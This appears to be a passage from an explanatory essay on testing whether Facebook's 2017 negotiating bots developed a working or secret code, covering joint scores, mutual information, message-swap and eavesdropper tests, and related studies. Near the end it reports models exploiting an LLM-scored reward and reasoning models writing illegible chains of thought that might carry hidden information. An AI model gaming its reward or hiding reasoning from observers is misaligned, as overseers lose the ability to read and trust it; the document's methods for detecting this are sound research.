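The quality of the deals can show whether the bots were exchanging useful information or just following a routine or tossing a coin, because a division that ignores the values earns the pair only 10 points on average. For example, in the published game with one book, one hat and three balls, the bot scored 10 and the person 6, for a total of 16. If they had swapped shares, the bot would have scored 0 and the person 4, for a total of 4, so the two totals average 10.

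The two totals add up to 20, as they would in any game. Across a division and its mirror image, each player receives every item once, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. If the game draws both players' values in the same way, a division and its mirror image must also have the same average total, which is 10 points however lopsided the division is.

The calculation assumes that both players' values follow the same distribution. The rules published by Lewis and colleagues treat both players alike, but in a limited set of games the balls might happen to be worth more to Alice than to Bob. A researcher can remove this problem by running every game twice and swapping the players' values the second time. A pair that always divides a given pool the same way will then have an average combined score of exactly 10.

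A test must count games that end without a deal as zero. In the 2017 results, two imitation bots averaged a combined 12.4 points in games where they reached a deal, but 10.9 over all their games. Counting only deals can make even silent bots look good. If each bot claimed the items it valued most and left the rest, the two would reach a deal only when their preferences happened to fit together, and those games have the highest totals.

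The study also needs enough games to detect a modest gain. If the joint score typically varied by about 4 points from game to game, the sampling error of the average would be about 0.4 points over 100 games and about 0.13 over 1,000. A true average of 10.9 would be fairly hard to tell from 10 with 100 games but easy with 1,000.

An average of about 10 with nearly perfect agreement would point to a routine or a coin toss. An average of 13 would be strong evidence of a working code or of surviving English, because the division would have to depend on at least one bot's values, and the other bot would have to enter the same division without seeing them. The rules don't allow an item to be worthless to both players, so the other bot could guess a little about those values, but most of the information would have to come from the messages.

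A low score would be harder to interpret. The bots might exchange accurate information about their values and still bargain badly, or one might hold out until the game ended without a deal. The joint score also doesn't show which words were useful, since "everything else" might influence the deal while the repeated "to me" has no effect.

### Whether Alice's words depend on Alice's values

The next test checks whether particular words are related to private values. Suppose a researcher takes 100 games with the same pool, including 50 in which the balls are worth nothing to Alice, and records which of the two phrases her first message contains in each game. The counts below are invented.

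| | "Balls have zero" | "Balls have a ball" |
|---|---|---|
| Balls worth nothing to Alice | 40 | 10 |
| Balls worth something to Alice | 10 | 40 |

With unrelated words and values, each cell's share would be about 0.25, so the mutual information is:

2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.25) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits

Knowing for certain whether the balls were worthless to Alice would take 1 bit, so the phrase would supply a little over a quarter of that.

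Mutual information calculated from a limited number of games is almost never exactly zero, even for unrelated quantities, because random counts rarely come out perfectly even. A standard approximation for the amount expected by chance is:

(rows − 1) × (columns − 1) ÷ (2 × games × ln 2) = 1 ÷ (200 × 0.693) = 0.007 bits

The observed 0.278 bits is about 40 times the chance figure, but that figure grows quickly as a researcher adds categories. With four levels of value and ten types of message, 100 games would show about 0.19 bits by chance on average. Lowe and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale, since symbols picked at random had a speaker consistency of 0.001 nats in their smallest games and 0.016 nats in their largest.

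A shuffling test doesn't rely on the approximation. The researcher shuffles the messages among the games thousands of times and recalculates the mutual information each time. For the table above, only about two shuffles in a billion would match or exceed 0.278 bits. A split of 28, 22, 22 and 28 would give 0.010 bits. That is above the chance average, but about a third of shuffles would match or exceed it.

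A significant result can still be misleading if something else affects both the words and the values. For example, both bots see how many balls there are, and a ball tends to be worth less when there are more of them. Shuffling only among games with the same pool prevents this. Alice's later messages are harder to interpret because they also respond to Bob's messages, and Bob's values are slightly related to Alice's. The researcher can avoid both problems by replaying the start of one game many times and changing only Alice's values.

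A researcher could also easily find a false pattern by trying many features, such as the number of full stops or whether a line ends in a stray "to". A researcher who tried 20 unrelated features would expect about one to pass a test with a 5% error rate by chance. To guard against this, the researcher could look for patterns in half of the games and test them on the other half.

If Alice's messages had no relationship to its values in any of these tests, a code for those values would be very unlikely. Finding a relationship would be much weaker evidence for one. Facebook's network receives a summary of the bot's values every time it chooses a word, so the values could affect the wording by accident, as the payoffs did in the experiment by Lowe and colleagues. The researcher would still have to find out whether Bob used the differences in wording.

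### Changing what Bob reads

To test Bob, the researcher stops a game just before Bob enters a division and replaces Alice's messages with ones Alice wrote in another game. The pool, Bob's values and Bob's own messages stay the same. Facebook's program assigns a probability to every possible division, so the researcher can detect a change in these probabilities even when Bob enters the same division.

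Some replacements should come from games in which Alice had the same values as in the original game, and others from games in which it had different values. Suppose the hat was worth a lot to Alice in the original game. The table shows how likely Bob might be to leave Alice the hat under three explanations, again with invented numbers.

| Messages Bob reads | Bob uses the information | Bob reacts only to the wording | Bob ignores the messages |
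|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| From a game where Alice also valued the hat | 68% | 45% | 70% |
| From a game where the hat was worthless to Alice | 25% | 45% | 70% |

The first pattern, repeated over many games, would be evidence that Bob responds to something in the text that reveals Alice's values. In the middle pattern, the text affects Bob in the same way whatever Alice's values are. This would fit a coin toss. It would also fit a meaningless phrase that happens to push Bob's network towards a generous division, a possibility Yarats and Lewis raised in 2017.

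The researcher should look at Bob's entry rather than the score. Alice's entry still depends on the original conversation, so if Bob follows the replacement messages, his entry may conflict with hers and both bots will score zero.

Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on a seemingly simpler test, which is to delete Alice's messages and see whether the bots do worse. Neural networks can fail when their input looks unlike anything in their training, and Bob never trained on conversations in which the other side was blank. If its choices became erratic, the cause might be the missing information or the unfamiliar input.

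Messages from other games still look like Alice's usual output. They may fit badly with what Bob has already written, but this affects both kinds of replacement equally, so a difference between the two is still informative.

### Training with scrambled messages

A researcher could also test whether the bots would have reached the same result without being able to communicate. The researcher trains new pairs the same way, but always gives each bot messages its partner wrote in a different game with the same pool. These bots can still learn a routine worth 10 points on average, but they can't learn anything about each other's current values.

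If ordinary pairs averaged 12.5 points and scrambled pairs 10, the messages would have added about 2.5 points per game. If both averaged 10, the messages would have brought no measurable benefit, as happened with the agents trained by Lowe and colleagues.

Equal scores would make a useful code unlikely but not impossible. Lowe and colleagues point out that agents can sometimes get the same reward through a learned convention as through communication, so a pair might rely on messages even where a convention would work equally well. Replacing messages in finished games would show whether the agents were relying on them.

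If the bots in the scrambled pairs also drifted into lines like "to me to me to me", that would show that the repetition does not require a partner that understands it. If only the ordinary pairs did so, the bots' adjustment to each other probably played a part in the drift, though the repetition might still carry no information.

Scrambling also adds noise to training, which could lower the scores for reasons unrelated to communication. Researchers could train another set of pairs from the start with every message replaced by the same fixed line. This avoids the problem with deleting messages from a finished game, because the bots would have learned to play with uninformative messages.

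### Negotiating agents that started without English

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, ran several such tests on the negotiation game that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, a variant of Facebook's. Two agents had to divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each had private values for the items. The agents started without any human language. On each turn, an agent proposed a division and could also send a string of symbols with no preset meaning. The game ended when one agent accepted the other's latest proposal.

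The researchers could hide the symbols, the proposals or both from the other agent. When they hid the proposals, an agent had to decide whether to accept a division it could not see. They also varied the maximum number of turns between 4 and 10. With a known limit, an agent could wait until the last moment to make a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept or get nothing.

Some agents were trained to maximise their own score, and others to maximise the pair's combined score. The table shows the average combined score as a share of the maximum possible.

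| What the agents could see | Trained for own score | Trained for combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symbols nor proposals | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Symbols and proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Only the agents that shared a score did better with symbols alone than with no communication. They had already reached 95% of the maximum without communicating, so a score of 0.99 would mean little without that baseline. Silent agents can do so well in this game partly because a single agent can claim everything it values and leave the rest. In Facebook's game, both bots have to enter the same division, so silence hurts their scores more.

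The researchers then trained a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, to work out the agents' private values from the messages and the pool. With no information, it got 20% of the values right. When the agents shared a score, it got 81% right for the agent that moved second but only 26% for the one that moved first. When the agents were selfish, it got 25% and 21%. Evidently, when the agents shared a score, only the one that moved second sent much information about its values, and the other used it to choose a good division.

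The agent that moved first often repeated itself. In one published game between agents that shared a score, it sent the symbol 3 six times in a row on both of its turns, while its partner sent 6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4. Alice's nearly constant lines therefore don't prove that Facebook's pair had no code. Bob might have been supplying the information, so the tests need to cover messages in both directions. But the selfish agents also mostly repeated one symbol, whatever the items were, and their messages carried no detectable information.

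The classifier also had to predict which division the agents would accept. For the selfish agents, it correctly predicted 94% of the items in the accepted division, but it did equally well when the researchers gave it only the pool, because these agents proposed taking everything regardless of the messages. For the agents that shared a score, the messages raised its accuracy from 57% to 80%.

Facebook's bots were selfish in the same sense, since each trained for its own points. Cao and colleagues note that their result fits a classic analysis in game theory, which predicts that messages that can't be verified and carry no penalty for sending stop being informative when the players' interests differ too much. Lazaridou and Baroni report similar failures among selfish agents in other games. These findings make it less likely that two of Facebook's bots would have invented a working code from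 nothing.

But Facebook's bots started with English phrases that already conveyed offers, and both had a strong incentive to be understood because conflicting entries earned each of them zero. Some of the original meaning may therefore have survived the drift. A rerun could test how much the scoring matters by using Liao and colleagues' version of the game, in which a player can also earn points for what its partner receives. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that bots with a shared score would be more likely to keep or develop informative messages.

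### Changing partners

If two bots share a private convention, it should fail when either of them gets a new partner. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) tested pairs of agents in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*. Each agent saw half of a picture, and after exchanging messages, both had to choose from ten captions the one that described the whole picture.

Agents trained as a pair often succeeded with each other, but when an agent played with a copy of itself, success fell to 10%, the level expected by chance. Each agent had learned to interpret its partner's messages but not messages like its own, so the pair had in effect developed two codes, one for each direction. In groups of three or more, where every agent trained with all the others, agents did about as well with copies of themselves as with other group members.

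Cope and Schoots found a similar drop when they paired agents from different training runs. The agents had trained through self-play on a game in which one had to tell the other which of three observations it had made. They always succeeded with copies of themselves but only 39% of the time with agents from other runs, close to the one third expected from guessing. The researchers then randomly reassigned the symbols before each training game so that a fixed code would no longer work. These agents learned to establish a code at the start of each game, and success between agents from different runs rose to 96%.

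To test the Facebook bots, a researcher would pair Alice with a Bob from another run, a copy of itself and the original imitation bot. If Alice did well with all of them, it would probably still be using English or something close to it. If it succeeded only with the Bob from its own run, their way of communicating would be specific to that pair.

That arrangement doesn't have to be a code, though. If one pair always gives Alice the balls and another always gives Alice the hats, a bot from one pair will conflict with a bot from the other even though neither has sent any information. Two copies of the first pair's Alice would also conflict, because both would claim the balls. The partner test is therefore useful mainly for pairs that have already passed the tests of information transfer.

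Bots can also adapt to each other without developing anything unreadable. In Facebook's game, the two larger models that Wang and colleagues trained together reached a deal with each other 97.4% of the time, but with copies of themselves only about 71% of the time. As with DeepSeek, they could still negotiate with another outside model, GLM-5.2. One reached a deal with it in 94.8% of games and the other in 92.9%.

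### Telling a working code from a secret one

Agreement, joint scores, replacement messages and scrambled training all help to show whether a code works, but not whether it is secret. Changing partners comes closer to testing secrecy, but a new partner's failure only shows that the code is unfamiliar, as Finnish is to someone who has never learned it.

A test for secrecy needs an eavesdropper that has a fair chance to learn the code, like the retrained Eve in the cryptography experiment. A researcher could train a new network on thousands of the bots' conversations and the true private values, then test whether it could work out the values in conversations it hadn't seen. Cao and colleagues' classifier did this with 81% accuracy, which shows that the agents' code was useful to them but that an observer could learn to interpret it.

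| What the bots are doing | Joint score | Bob follows the values behind replacement messages | Works with a new partner | Trained eavesdropper can read the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a fixed routine | About 10 | No | Only by luck | No |
| Using the text as a coin toss | About 10 | No | Only by luck | No |
| Bargaining well in English | Above 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Using an unfamiliar code well | Above 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
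| Using a secret code well | Above 10 | Yes | No | No |

A trained eavesdropper would also fail on random text, so its failure is evidence of secrecy only if the other tests show that the messages carried information.

A code between Facebook's bots could hardly have been secret from anyone with access to the program, including the researchers. They could copy Bob, give the copy any message and watch how its choices changed. The copy would be able to extract any information from the text that Bob could.

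### Whether anyone has repeated the joint training

It is unclear whether anyone has rerun the joint training with Facebook's released code. Several later projects built on the 2017 method but kept one bot fixed. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) describes training a negotiating bot against a fixed copy of the imitation model. *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (2021) does the same, calling the learning bot Alice and the fixed one Bob, and explains that earlier researchers fixed the partner to stabilise training. These projects aimed to build bots that could negotiate with people, which was a good reason to avoid language drift.

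Wang and colleagues trained both sides, but with newer language models and several precautions. In a separate task, one model tried to persuade a simulated customer to accept a follow-up contact. The researchers also ran this task without two of the precautions, so the models no longer practised against older versions of their partners and both sides updated on the same schedule. After about 25 rounds of training, the sales model's score began to fall and its messages became repetitive templates. The researchers stopped the run at round 39 of a planned 90.

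This is some of the best recent evidence about how joint training can go wrong. The repetition came with worse performance, which is a counterexample to the idea that two learning bots become repetitive because repetition is efficient. The result doesn't show that Facebook's bots also got worse, because the models, the task and the scoring were all different.

In another version of the sales task, both models trained for a shared reward and developed habits that raised it but did not work on outside customers. The sales model got at least one agreement in three attempts from 38.0% of test customers, compared with 89.6% when each model had its own reward. A high score within a pair can therefore come from exploiting the scoring system, especially when another language model awards the points, as it did here. Facebook's game is harder to exploit in this way because a fixed rule calculates the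 score from the items.

Rerunning Facebook's experiment could show how often joint training leads to a working code, a routine or useless text, but a new pair of agents might develop differently from Bob and Alice, the pair in the published transcript. Settling the question for Bob and Alice would require their saved parameters or a large set of original logs that include their private values.

### Unreadable text in current reasoning models

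A related question has come up with reasoning models, which write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes experiments in which researchers trained small reasoning models on mathematics problems. Several training set-ups produced high accuracy along with strange reasoning containing nonsensical tokens, especially at high sampling temperatures, which make a model choose unlikely tokens more often.

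Such a model has no separate partner, but its later steps can depend on what it wrote earlier, so the strange tokens might store something useful. The high accuracy doesn't show that they do, because the readable steps alone might explain it. The odd tokens might have remained because training rewarded everything in a successful solution. Facebook's bots could have picked up their repetitions in the same way.

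A direct test would be to remove the strange tokens from a partly finished solution, let the model continue and measure its accuracy. Unchanged accuracy over many problems would suggest that the model didn't need them. A drop would be harder to interpret, because deleting tokens also creates unfamiliar input, as blanking Alice's messages would for Bob. A better comparison would be to replace them with strange tokens from other problems. If accuracy fell only after this swap, the original tokens probably carried information about the problem being solved.

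Researchers could also train a second model with a penalty for nonsensical tokens. If it became as accurate as the first, the tokens would not be necessary for solving the problems, although the first model might still rely on them.
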